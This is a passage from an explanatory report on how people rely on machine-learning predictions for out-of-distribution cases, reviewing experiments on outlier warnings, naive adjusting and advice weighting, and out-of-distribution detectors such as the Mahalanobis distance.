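The way Liu and colleagues picked the test cases may also have exaggerated how much the gap narrowed. They drew the pools of 180 inliers and 180 outliers five times and kept the draw in which the model's accuracy differed most between the two. With pools of this size, chance makes the ICPSR difference vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the largest of five differences will, on average, be about 6 points above the true one. The choice probably affected people's accuracy less than the model's, since only some of the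 cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Part of the model's 13-point fall on ICPSR may therefore come from drawing young defendants who happened to be unusually hard for it to predict.

On ICPSR outliers, people with the model's help did not significantly outperform the model alone, even though people and the model were about equally accurate on their own, at 55.9 and 55.0 per cent. Some researchers had suggested that similar accuracy would let people with a model's help do better than the model alone, but it does not help if people cannot tell which of the model's predictions are wrong.

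### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

To see whether people behaved differently on outliers, Liu and colleagues counted how often participants gave the same answer as the model, separately for the model's right and wrong predictions.

| Task | Agreement with right predictions | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Lower on outliers in five of six conditions | Lower on outliers in all six conditions |
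| COMPAS | No significant difference | Lower on outliers in three of six conditions |
| Biographies | Higher on outliers | No significant difference in five of six conditions |

On ICPSR, people agreed with fewer of the model's mistakes when the defendant was young, but also with fewer of its correct predictions. On COMPAS, only agreement with mistakes fell. On the biographies, people agreed with more of the model's correct predictions when the text was short, and with about as many of its mistakes.

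These results look better when judged by how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to make this distinction and act on it. People generally agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones on outliers in all three tasks, but on inliers they clearly did so only for the biographies. So participants distinguished right predictions from wrong ones somewhat better where the model was weaker, as Liu and colleagues had predicted.

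It is much less clear that participants did this by trusting the model less. Agreement with wrong ICPSR predictions fell in all six conditions, including None/None, where participants never saw the model and so can't have withheld trust from it. These participants made the same mistakes as the model less often on young defendants than on older ones. The COMPAS results are similar. Of the three conditions in which agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly, only Interactive/Static displayed the predictions during the test.

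*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if a person's own first answer matches the model's, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the model. Researchers need to record the first answer, show the prediction, and then see whether the person switches. Over-reliance then means switching from a right answer to the model's wrong one, and correct reliance means switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one. The third apartment experiment, described earlier, used this order, but Liu and colleagues' test showed the prediction together with the case.

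One result does suggest that contact with the model made a difference. Agreement with correct ICPSR predictions fell on outliers in every condition except None/None. People who had seen the model at work, even if only in practice, may have followed it less on young defendants, which would have been a mistake in these cases because the predictions were correct. The evidence is also indirect, because finding a significant drop in five conditions but not in the sixth does not prove that the sixth was different.

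The result for the biographies also has a simpler explanation. Agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as giving the correct answer. People working alone were right on 68 per cent of the short biographies and 64 per cent of the long ones, so even without seeing the model's predictions, they would probably have agreed with more of the correct ones on the short texts. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that people feel more confident about longer texts and so overrule more correct predictions. If so, their confidence was misplaced, because they were less accurate on the longer texts.

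The test also differed from covariate shift in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues balanced the outcomes within each band of ages or text lengths, so that, for example, half the defendants in every age band broke the terms of their release. Balancing can change how often defendants with given features break those terms, whereas covariate shift leaves this relation unchanged from the training data. It also made age almost useless for predicting the outcome. Participants who believed that young defendants are riskier, or safer, would have gained nothing by acting on that belief, even if it was correct for defendants in general.

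### What interactive explanations did

Liu and colleagues expected people to find a model's weak points more easily if they could experiment with it. In the reoffending tasks, participants could move a slider to make a defendant older, or change the type of offence, and see whether the prediction changed. A table beside the controls listed every feature with its weight. In the biographies, they could delete any word and see how the prediction changed.

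Compared with static help, these tools had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with wrong predictions. In both reoffending tasks, however, people with interactive help throughout rated the help during the test as more useful than people with static help throughout did. On the biographies, the ratings did not differ significantly. If an organisation asked its overseers whether such a tool helped, they could therefore say yes even though it had not improved their decisions.

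The interactive tools may have directed attention to the wrong features. After the reoffending tasks, participants named the three features that had influenced them most. On ICPSR, the features most correlated with the outcome were previous failures to appear in court, arrests and convictions. Participants who had used the interactive tools named convictions less often than other participants did, and named age and type of offence more often. On COMPAS, they named race and sex more often. Race was one of the three features most correlated with the outcome there, so considering it was not a statistical mistake, but Liu and colleagues worry that the tools strengthened people's existing biases.

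In a preliminary study, 15 participants thought aloud as they worked. Some barely touched the tools and others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used the controls in the first few examples to learn how the model behaved and then stopped. People also disagreed with the model when an explanation contradicted their intuitions. One participant questioned why a violent offence should make a defendant less likely to break the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because they have more to lose, but participants had trouble thinking of a reason.

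People cannot reliably identify a model's errors by looking for patterns that contradict their intuition. A surprising pattern may be a real one that the model found in thousands of records, or it may hold for older defendants and fail for younger ones. The interactive tools gave participants no way to tell which. A participant who moved the age slider from 40 to 20 would see a new prediction, but nothing to show that the training data included nobody aged 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tools should tell users how similar a case is to the training data.

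People in the interactive conditions also took longer to finish, about 12 minutes compared with 7 for the others. The extra time the tools required matters much more for an overseer with a queue of cases than it does in an experiment.

### The opposite result

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on the same question, in which people relied on a model more when the data were out-of-distribution than when they were in-distribution. This is more worrying for human oversight than the opposite result would be, because it means people rely on the model most where it is least reliable.

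They also tested two ways to reduce over-reliance. Making people more aware that a model may perform differently on different data worked, but a visual display of the data distributions and the model's performance did not seem to help. With a display, people have to work out for themselves that a case far from the training data may get a bad prediction. They may act more readily on that conclusion when it is stated directly, as it was in the red message in the apartment experiments.

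Relying more on a model for unfamiliar cases can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Suppose an estate agent and a pricing model each make an independent estimate, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The most accurate way to combine the two is a weighted average in which the model's weight is

a² / (a² + b²),

where a is the agent's typical error and b is the model's. On ordinary flats, where both typically miss by 50,000 euros, the model should get a weight of 0.5. On a flat of 200 square metres, the agent is less sure and typically misses by 150,000 euros. If the agent assumes that the model is as accurate as ever, the formula gives the model a weight of 0.9. But if the model's typical error on such flats has risen to 200,000 euros, the correct weight is only 0.36.

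The agent in this example correctly recognises that large flats are hard to price, and so relies on the model more. The agent's mistake is in the third of the four steps, judging whether the departure from the training data affects the prediction. Telling the agent that the model may also do worse on large flats would address this mistake, which fits the effect of greater awareness in Chiang and Yin's experiment. The example is only a possible explanation of their main result.

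### Why the two experiments might differ

The most obvious candidate is what participants knew about the training data. Liu and colleagues did not show participants how similar a defendant or a biography was to the training cases, but they describe Chiang and Yin's participants as aware of the shift. Reliance on the model for outliers nevertheless rose in Chiang and Yin's experiment, so knowing that the data have changed is not enough to make people cautious, although it may still be necessary.

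The experiments may also have differed in how easy the shift was to notice. Every participant in the reoffending tasks could see a defendant's age, but most people would not find a 22-year-old defendant unusual, and nothing indicated that 25 was an important boundary. The length of a biography was just as visible and even less likely to seem important. Participants probably did not recognise these cases as outliers. Their agreement with the model could still change because the cases were different. This fits the finding that agreement with wrong ICPSR predictions fell even among people who never saw the model.

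People's confidence in their own judgement may matter more than either of these. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied people who get little information about a model's accuracy. These people judge the model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. An overseer who does this will tend to build trust on ordinary cases, where both usually do well, and may then carry that trust over to outliers, where agreement is no longer a good guide and the overseer has less confidence in their own judgement to weigh against the model's prediction.

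The idea that low confidence leads people to rely on a model fits some of Liu and colleagues' results but not others. Participants in the preliminary study felt more confident about the biographies than about ICPSR, because a biography seemed to contain the information they needed and a defendant's record did not. If the idea is right, people should have followed the model more on young defendants, who were harder for them to judge, but their agreement with it fell. That would be strong evidence against the idea if agreement measured reliance, but on ICPSR much of the fall seems unrelated to the model's advice.

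I would rely more on Chiang and Yin's finding for what happens when people are unsure of their own judgement, and more on Liu and colleagues' results for whether people and models make the same mistakes. The two are compatible because people working alone can make different errors from a model on outliers, yet still give up their own correct answers once they see the model's prediction. To test this, researchers could record people's first answers on inliers and outliers, show them the prediction, and separately vary whether they know the training range and how hard they find the cases.

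Neither experiment establishes how professionals would behave. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their online participants are not representative of judges. Judges have more experience with young defendants and are probably more confident. Greater confidence would reduce over-reliance, but it would also make judges overrule more correct predictions unless they were also more accurate.

### Evidence since 2021

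Later experiments give more reason to distinguish lower reliance from better reliance. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Participants gave a first answer, saw the model's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. Beforehand, some had practised finding faults in the model's advice and explanations on eight reviews, and learned after each whether the advice was correct.

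He and colleagues argued that such practice would be useful because a model's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on out-of-distribution data. They expected people to become better at judging when to follow the model's advice. Instead, people came to underestimate the model and relied on it less, without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses early gave people a lasting poor impression. The experiment did not compare inliers with outliers, but an overseer who first sees a model fail on outliers might likewise underestimate it and reject its good predictions on ordinary cases.

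Relying too little on a model is also a common problem. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too weakly to a model's predictions, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. People also put in less effort when the model gave a confident prediction. Agarwal and colleagues did not report separate results for outliers, where this drop in effort would be especially harmful. A model can be confident and wrong on inputs unlike its training data, and its confidence would then discourage the checking that could expose the error.

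*Warnings and Endorsements*, which does compare inliers with outliers, suggests a third answer to the question of which way reliance moves. It hypothesizes that people adjust a model's predictions by too similar an amount on both, when they should adjust more on outliers. Suppose a pricing model is about 10,000 euros too high on ordinary flats and 200,000 too high on very large ones. An agent who habitually takes 30,000 euros off every prediction will make the ordinary prices worse, at 20,000 too low, and leave the large flats 170,000 too high. By making the same correction everywhere, the agent relies too little on the model for most flats and far too much for the few that matter most.

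## Warnings, endorsements and short lessons for overseers

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Kris Ferreira, Maya Balakrishnan and Jordan Tong use the term "naive adjusting" for correcting a model by much the same amount on every case. As a remedy, they tested a simple message that tells people whether an input is an outlier or an inlier, and it brought people's predictions considerably closer to the best ones. The message helps people notice an outlier, but they still have to work out how much to correct the model.

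### One correction for two kinds of case

Suppose a model forecasts how many lunches a canteen will sell, and was trained on days between 0 and 30 degrees. On such days its forecasts are 2 lunches too high on average. On days of 40 degrees, when fewer people want a hot meal, they are 20 too high. The manager should take off 2 lunches on an ordinary day and 20 on a very hot one. A manager who knows only that the forecasts tend to be high might take off 11 every day, which would make them 9 too low on ordinary days and leave them 9 too high on hot ones.

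The same habit would do no harm if all the days were alike. The manager would be right on average if he or she took off 2 every day in a mild year, or 20 every day in a permanent heatwave.

When some days are hot and others ordinary, no constant correction is right for both. If half the days are hot, every constant from 2 to 20 leaves an average error of 9 lunches, because each extra lunch the manager takes off improves the hot days and worsens the ordinary ones equally. To reduce the error further, the manager has to take off more on hot days than on ordinary ones. The ideal corrections, 2 on ordinary days and 20 on hot ones, differ by 18. If the manager's corrections differ by a smaller amount d, the errors on an ordinary day and a hot day add up to at least 18 − d. For example, a manager who takes off 8 on ordinary days and 14 on hot ones has a d of 6 and is wrong by 6 lunches on each.

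Outliers are usually much rarer than this. If only one day in twenty is hot, the constant correction with the smallest average error is 2. The average error is then 0.9 lunches, but all of it comes from the hot days, when the forecast is still 18 too high. A manager who learns from experience will probably settle near this correction, and the canteen's average error will not show that anything is wrong.

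### The three experiments

In DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' first experiment, which ran online, each participant adjusted an algorithm's predictions for only inliers, only outliers or a mixture of the two. The final predictions of people who faced a mixture were 143 to 176 per cent further from the optimal ones than those of the others.

People who faced only outliers came closer to the best prediction, so an inability to make large corrections can't fully explain why people do badly on a mixture. Outlier blindness, the poor perception of rare values described earlier, may still contribute, because people should perceive extreme values more precisely when a stream contains only outliers and those values become expected.

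The second experiment added warnings, shown when a case's feature values made it an outlier, and endorsements, shown when they made it an inlier. Warnings reduced the average distance from the optimal prediction by 35 per cent, endorsements by 28 per cent, and the two together by 49 per cent. If these reductions applied to the differences in the first experiment, people who saw both messages would still be 24 to 41 per cent further from the optimal prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. This comparison between separate experiments is rough, but it suggests that the messages remove most of the extra error that comes from mixing inliers and outliers.

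It is a little surprising that adding endorsements helps, because if a program warns about every outlier, any case without a warning must be an inlier and the endorsement adds no information. Participants apparently didn't fully draw this conclusion. Endorsements may also help because naive adjusting damages good predictions. The manager who takes off 11 lunches turns an ordinary forecast that was 2 too high into one that is 9 too low. An endorsement is a reminder to leave such a forecast nearly alone.

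This is stronger evidence than the apartment experiments gave for their red message, because the measure penalised overcorrection as well as undercorrection.

The percentages would overstate an organisation's gain in accuracy, however, because even the best forecast misses the actual outcome by some amount. Suppose lunch sales vary around the best possible forecast with a standard deviation of 20. A manager whose forecasts are 9 away from the best one has a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(9² + 20²), or 21.9. Reducing the 9 by 35 per cent lowers the typical error by only 5 per cent, to 20.8. On a hot day when the manager's forecast is 18 away from the best one, the same 35 per cent reduction lowers the typical error by 14 per cent.

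The third experiment included what DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call "fringeliers", cases with feature values slightly outside the range of the training data. A simple warning could do harm in such cases. Suppose the canteen model's forecast is 2 lunches too high at 30 degrees, and this error rises steadily to 20 at 40 degrees. At 31 degrees the forecast is only 3.8 too high, but the program issues the same warning as at 40. A manager who subtracts 20 whenever a warning appears will make this forecast 16.2 too low, while one who subtracts 11 every day will make it 7.2 too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues nevertheless found that the benefits of warnings and endorsements were robust to fringeliers.

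An organisation could also avoid the problem by warning only about cases far enough outside the range. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) considers a system that hands unfamiliar cases to a person, and notes that the algorithm may still do better than the person on cases not too far from its training data. It suggests using a small amount of data from after deployment to adjust how unusual a case must be before the system hands it over. The canteen could similarly use its warmer days to find the temperature above which the manager's forecasts beat the model's.

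### What a warning leaves to the overseer

With a warning, the overseer can largely skip the first two of the four steps, knowing the training distribution and comparing the input with it. The warning also helps with the third step by suggesting that the prediction may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low, or by how much.

Warnings brought participants in the second experiment closer to the optimal prediction, so they must have had some idea how to correct for an outlier once they knew they were looking at one. An overseer without that knowledge would gain less from warnings and might still correct too little, as people probably did after the red message in the apartment experiments.

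Overseers can learn the right correction from the outcomes of earlier cases that came with a warning, but they learn slowly because outliers are rare. Suppose the canteen model's errors on hot days average 20 lunches with a standard deviation of 12. An average over four hot days will typically be wrong by 6 lunches (12/√4), and an average over 36 hot days by 2. If one working day in fifty is that hot, it will take about seven years to collect 36 of them, and the canteen may well have a different model by then.

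Different outliers may also need opposite corrections. Suppose the canteen model's forecasts are 20 lunches too high in a heatwave and 20 too low in a hard frost, when nobody wants to walk to a restaurant. If the program gives the same warning for both and they are equally common, the average error on warned days is zero, and a manager looking for a single correction for all of them would conclude that the forecasts need none. A warning that shows the temperature and whether it is above or below the training range would prevent this mistake.

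With endorsements, the risk is that a person does harm by adjusting the forecast at all. In the canteen, an uncorrected forecast is only 2 lunches too high on an ordinary day, so a reliable endorsement could be a reason to use the model's forecast unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their fact-checking study. The best policy they found automates cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the gain came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible amount. But a model can be confident about an outlier, so under covariate shift this policy might automate some of the cases that most need a person.

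### Which outliers would trigger a warning

The warnings would help most with outliers that people are unlikely to notice, but a program that checks each feature against its training range will miss some of these too. It would flag the 40-degree day but not the large flat, described earlier, that is cheap to heat.

If the same program also issued endorsements, it would endorse that flat. The endorsement would be worse than no message, because an agent who had begun to question the heating cost might stop after seeing it. An organisation could reduce this danger by requiring stronger evidence for an endorsement than the fact that every value lies within its usual range.

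When a model uses engineered features, whether a program catches an outlier depends on which values it checks. In the earlier example of the shop whose weekly sales jumped from 2 to 30, checking only the weekly sales would miss the outlier, but checking the model's inputs would catch it because they include the growth ratio. The manager would still need a warning in familiar terms, such as "sales rose fifteenfold, and the training data has no increase above threefold".

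A program that warns whenever a feature's value falls outside its training range can produce too many warnings if the model has many features. If the training data contain n records of a continuous feature, a new value from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values. The probability that it ranks first or last, and so falls outside the training range, is 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 records and 50 independent features, about 9.5 per cent of ordinary cases will have at least one value outside its range. If one case in a hundred is a real outlier and the program catches them all, only about one warning in ten will be correct.

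With 100,000 records, about nine in ten warnings would be for real outliers. But the training range also widens with more records, so some rather extreme values no longer trigger a warning. For a normally distributed feature, the range typically extends about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the average with 1,000 records and about 4.4 with 100,000. A single mistyped record can widen it much further.

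*Warnings and Endorsements* also cites work on detecting outliers with the Mahalanobis distance. A warning based on this distance would appear for the large flat with the low heating cost, but the agent couldn't tell from the number alone which two values to compare.

*Explainable outlier detection through decision tree conditioning* (2020) describes a method that could supply the missing explanation. For a given feature, a decision tree uses yes-or-no conditions on the other features to divide the records into groups with similar values. The method flags values outside the usual interval for their group and explains each flag by listing the group's conditions and normal values. For the flat, the explanation might be that 600 euros is unusually low for heating a flat of more than 80 square metres, which usually costs about 1,200. An agent could check this against the energy bill or ask when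 the building was insulated.

### Constant weights on advice

People can also fail to vary their reliance on a model when they know something that it doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight each time, whether or not they have useful private information. If m is the algorithm's prediction, h is the person's own and w is the constant weight, the final prediction is

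wm + (1 − w)h.

Suppose the canteen's model forecasts 100 lunches on each of two days, which is correct given the weather and the day of the week. The manager is worse at judging these influences and would guess 80 from them alone. On the second day, the manager also knows about a conference that will add 40 lunches, and so guesses 120. The table shows the results if the manager gives both predictions a weight of 0.5.

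| | Model | Manager's own guess | Average of the two | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conference | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Conference | 100 | 120 | 110 | 140 |

On the first day, the manager should have copied the model's forecast. On the second, the average is 30 lunches too low because it gives too little weight to the news of the conference. Changing the weight from day to day would help, but even ignoring the model on the second day would give only 120. The best method is to start from the model's 100 and add the 40 lunches it could not have predicted.

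Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

Two further experiments tested remedies. In one, participants had feature transparency, meaning they could see which information the algorithm used but not how it used it, and this reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. In the other, an intervention encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, as in the conference example, and this reduced error by 34 per cent. Feature transparency helps people notice that they know something the algorithm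 doesn't. The second intervention also helps them correct the algorithm's prediction, because it gives them a way to turn that knowledge into a number.

The benefit of feature transparency is hard to reconcile with the apartment experiments, where the people who could see that the formula left out bedrooms made the smallest corrections to its prediction for the odd apartment. But they also saw the coefficients, and a plain list of features might have been more useful.

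Someone who adjusts naively, always taking off 11 lunches, makes the same correction however wrong the forecast looks. Someone who weights advice naively, always giving the model the same weight, departs further from it as their disagreement with it grows. This is better for outliers, but the correction is often still too small. In the third apartment experiment, people gave the model an average weight of about 0.6. If an estate agent gave that weight to the model's price of a million euros for the flat of 200 square metres, and their own estimate were the correct 800,000, their final price would be 920,000, which leaves more than half of the error.

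Private information and outliers are also different problems. A conference is private information even if the canteen's model was trained on hundreds of conference days, because the model doesn't receive that feature. A temperature of 40 degrees is an outlier because the training data stopped at 30, even though the model receives the temperature. A manager who knows only that the model uses temperature might reasonably conclude that the forecast already allows for the heat. So feature transparency could make this kind of outlier harder to catch, unless the manager also learns where the training data stopped.

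### Teaching people about a model's weaknesses

Lessons are an alternative to warnings when no program can reliably pick out the outliers. After their 2021 experiment on covariate shift, Chiang and Yin turned to education in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). A lesson in machine-learning literacy might explain that models learn from past records and can do badly on inputs unlike those records. This would help people judge whether an outlier matters. But the canteen manager would still need to know this model's training range and to remember the lesson on the first very hot day, perhaps months later.

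In the experiment on fake hotel reviews described earlier, He and colleagues tried teaching people with examples of a model's mistakes. Participants judged ten reviews, practised on eight, and then judged ten more. The model was right on 80 per cent of each set of ten. During the practice, participants judged the model's advice and corrected the coloured highlights that marked the most influential words, then learned which ones they had missed. A control group of 57 people judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, without feedback.

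The table shows the changes among the 177 people who had the practice, and among the 58 of them who saw the model's worst cases first.

| | All, before | All, after | Worst cases first, before | Worst cases first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 68% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
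| Switched when the model was right | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept their own answer when the model was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Before the practice, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 38 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Afterwards, they accepted good advice less often and were no better at resisting bad advice. The figures for bad advice are uncertain because the model was wrong on only two reviews in each set of ten.

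The practice cases may have misled people. He and colleagues deliberately chose eight cases of which the model got four wrong, because they wanted to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing the model's real accuracy. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time would make four or more mistakes in eight cases only about 6 per cent of the time. Anyone who took the practice cases as a fair sample would have had good reason to trust the model less, but people needed to trust it more, since anyone who copied it would have been right 80 per cent of the time.

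This explanation has a weakness, because people also underestimated the model before the practice. Across all the groups, including the control group, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews and 5.8 of the last ten, when the true figure was 8. The practice doesn't seem to have changed their estimate of the model's accuracy much, but it may have made them more willing to act on an estimate that was already too low. People who performed best on the first ten reviews also gave higher and more accurate estimates of the model's performance, which suggests that the weaker participants were not the ones who most needed to learn scepticism.

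There is moderate evidence that the practice backfired. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but a comparison of all the groups found no significant difference in how their reliance changed. The experiment also took participants about 51 minutes, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. The order of the practice cases may matter, though this effect wasn't significant either. Of the people who saw the model's best cases first, 14 out of 60 matched or beat its accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 9 out of 58 who saw its worst cases first and 11 out of 57 in the control group.

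Teaching overseers about outliers poses a similar difficulty. If outliers make up 1 per cent of cases, a representative set of twenty examples will usually contain none, so the teacher has to include a higher proportion of them than the overseer will meet. Telling learners how common outliers are might stop them from distrusting the model everywhere. The lesson could also pair each outlier with a similar inlier that the model predicts well, such as a day of 40 degrees with a day of 28, so that learners practise making two different corrections. In their experiment, He and colleagues taught neither of these things. Participants gave yes-or-no answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether practice helps people correct a number by the right amount.

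A lesson could instead give overseers a rule for when to trust the model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studies how people can identify in advance the kinds of case where a model is trustworthy, and delegate only those to it. It suggests that these are harder to identify among out-of-distribution examples, because the model's behaviour there is likely to be more spurious. For the canteen, the rule could be to check the model's forecast for any day above 30 degrees. A manager can learn that in a minute if somebody has already looked up the temperatures in the training data.

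## Automatic detectors and displays of the training data

A program can issue the warnings described in the last section only if it can tell which inputs are outliers. For a pricing model with a few features, it can compare each value with the training range. This doesn't work for a photograph, because any pixel in an ordinary picture can have almost any brightness. For such inputs, an organisation can use an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unlike the training data an input is. It can also show the overseer training examples for comparison. Detectors easily catch outliers that look nothing like the training data but miss many that resemble it. When outliers are rare, most of the detectors' alerts are false.

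### How a detector scores an input

A neural network that classifies photographs passes each one through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. In the later layers, photographs of the same class tend to have similar lists. These lists are the network's internal representation of the photographs.

A common detector applies the Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, to this representation. The developer runs the training photographs through the network and records the list f(x) for each photograph x at a chosen layer. For each class c, the developer then calculates the average list, μ_c, and for the data as a whole the covariance matrix Σ of the deviations from these averages. When a new photograph arrives, the program calculates its squared distance to the nearest class average:

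M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The developer usually sets the cutoff so that 95 per cent of ordinary photographs fall below it, and the program flags anything above it. The method is convenient because it needs no examples of outliers and works on a network that has already been trained.

However, a network's representation may leave out information that its training task didn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used this kind of detector to pick out pictures of dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen outlier as more unusual than a randomly chosen inlier, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The training task hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its representations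 of the two overlapped.

Other detectors flag inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. But a photograph of two objects can be ambiguous and still be typical of the training data, and a network can classify an object with high confidence even if nothing like it was in the training data. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on 14 networks, setting them to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images. On average, the detectors missed more than 60 per cent of the outliers.

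### A confidence score for health apps

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) applied detectors to three health models in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. One model classifies skin lesion photographs, one classifies lung sounds, and one looks for Parkinson's disease in a phone's motion readings. The table shows each model's accuracy on its own test data and on data from elsewhere, and how much of that outside data the distance-based detector flagged.

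| Model | New data | Accuracy, own test data | Accuracy, new data | New data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Another set of skin images | 92.1% | 74.0% | 10.1% |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 78.5% | 2.1% | 45.6% |
| Parkinson's | Healthy people imitating patients | 82.0% | 26.7% | 98.0% |
| Skin lesions | Photographs of faces | 92.1% | No correct answer | 100% |

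The skin model classified every face as a vascular lesion, and the detector flagged every face as out-of-distribution. A user would probably realise without the detector that a portrait is the wrong kind of picture. A detector is more useful for skin images from another source, which look much like the training images, but this one missed nine out of ten of them.

Park and colleagues then converted the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that 95 per cent of ordinary inputs score between 90 and 100 and inputs beyond the cutoff score lower. The score measures how much an input resembles the training data, but a patient who sees "95" may well take it for the chance that the diagnosis is correct. On this scale, about 54 per cent of the recordings from the other stethoscope would score at least 90. The lung model was right on only 2.1 per cent of all these recordings,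 so it was right on at most 4 per cent of those with a high score (2.1/54.4).

To see how people respond to the score, Park and colleagues recruited 192 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 24 simulated results. These covered the three types of data, positive and negative diagnoses, and ordinary inputs and outliers, each with and without the score. The screen always showed the model's accuracy as 90 per cent. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

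People trusted results more when they saw a high score (effect size 0.48, close to the usual threshold of 0.5 for a large effect) and less when they saw a low one (0.32). The effects on willingness to make a decision were smaller, at 0.20 for high scores and 0.16 for low ones. The score therefore raised trust in results for ordinary inputs somewhat more than it lowered trust for outliers, although a safeguard is mainly needed for outliers.

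The study measured participants' trust and willingness to decide, not whether they decided correctly. Ordinary inputs always received high scores and outliers always received low ones, so participants never had to deal with a detector's mistakes. They also had no money or health at stake.

Park and colleagues also report that participants learned which inputs the models could handle. After seeing the results for each type of data, participants picked the inputs they thought suitable from five examples. The overlap between their choices and the correct ones (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion. This is weak evidence of learning, because participants didn't take the test beforehand and because someone who picked all five examples would score 0.6 if three were suitable.

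### Marks that detectors overlook

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors can, surprisingly, be worse at catching inputs that look stranger. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching for, and Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors.

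Researchers trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained ink or a colour chart. The lesions were reddish-brown, and most detectors were better at catching red marks than black, green or purple ones. For the Mahalanobis detector, the AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black. The gap also appeared when the researchers digitally recoloured the same charts, so it did not come from other differences between the photographs.

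An experiment on chest X-rays provides further evidence that the effect depends on which features the network has learned. The networks had learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the outliers were X-rays with a small square added. The detector's AUROC was on average 6.3 per cent lower when the square was dark than when it was bright. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead 4.3 per cent lower for bright squares.

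This is probably because the Mahalanobis distance discounts differences in directions where the training data vary a lot. Suppose one entry in a network's representation has a standard deviation of 10 among the training photographs, and another, unrelated entry has one of 1. An ink mark that changes the first entry by 5 adds only (5/10)², or 0.25, to the squared distance, while the same change in the second entry adds 25. Anthony and colleagues found that the colour of the marks mostly affected directions with high variance, though the correlation was moderate (0.47).

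This discount is often useful. In the example of floor area and heating cost, it correctly gives a large flat with a high heating cost a low distance. In the ink example, it hides a change that matters, since the skin model's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink than on ordinary ones, and 9 points lower with black ink.

Average AUROC fell by 7.1 points between similar and dissimilar marks for detectors that use the network's internal representation, and by 1.5 points for those that rely mainly on its output. But the output-based detectors were not generally better, since many did only slightly better than guessing on the colour charts, whatever the colour.

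Anthony and colleagues reduced the gap for several detectors by removing the five directions most sensitive to colour. This requires someone to suspect that colour is the problem and collect examples of it. Varying the colours of the training photographs had inconsistent effects, and strong variation lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

A dermatologist would see purple ink immediately, so a person can notice some outliers that a detector misses. But the dermatologist is used to ignoring ink, so they may fail at the third of the four steps, judging whether it affects the prediction.

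### Performance in 2025 and 2026

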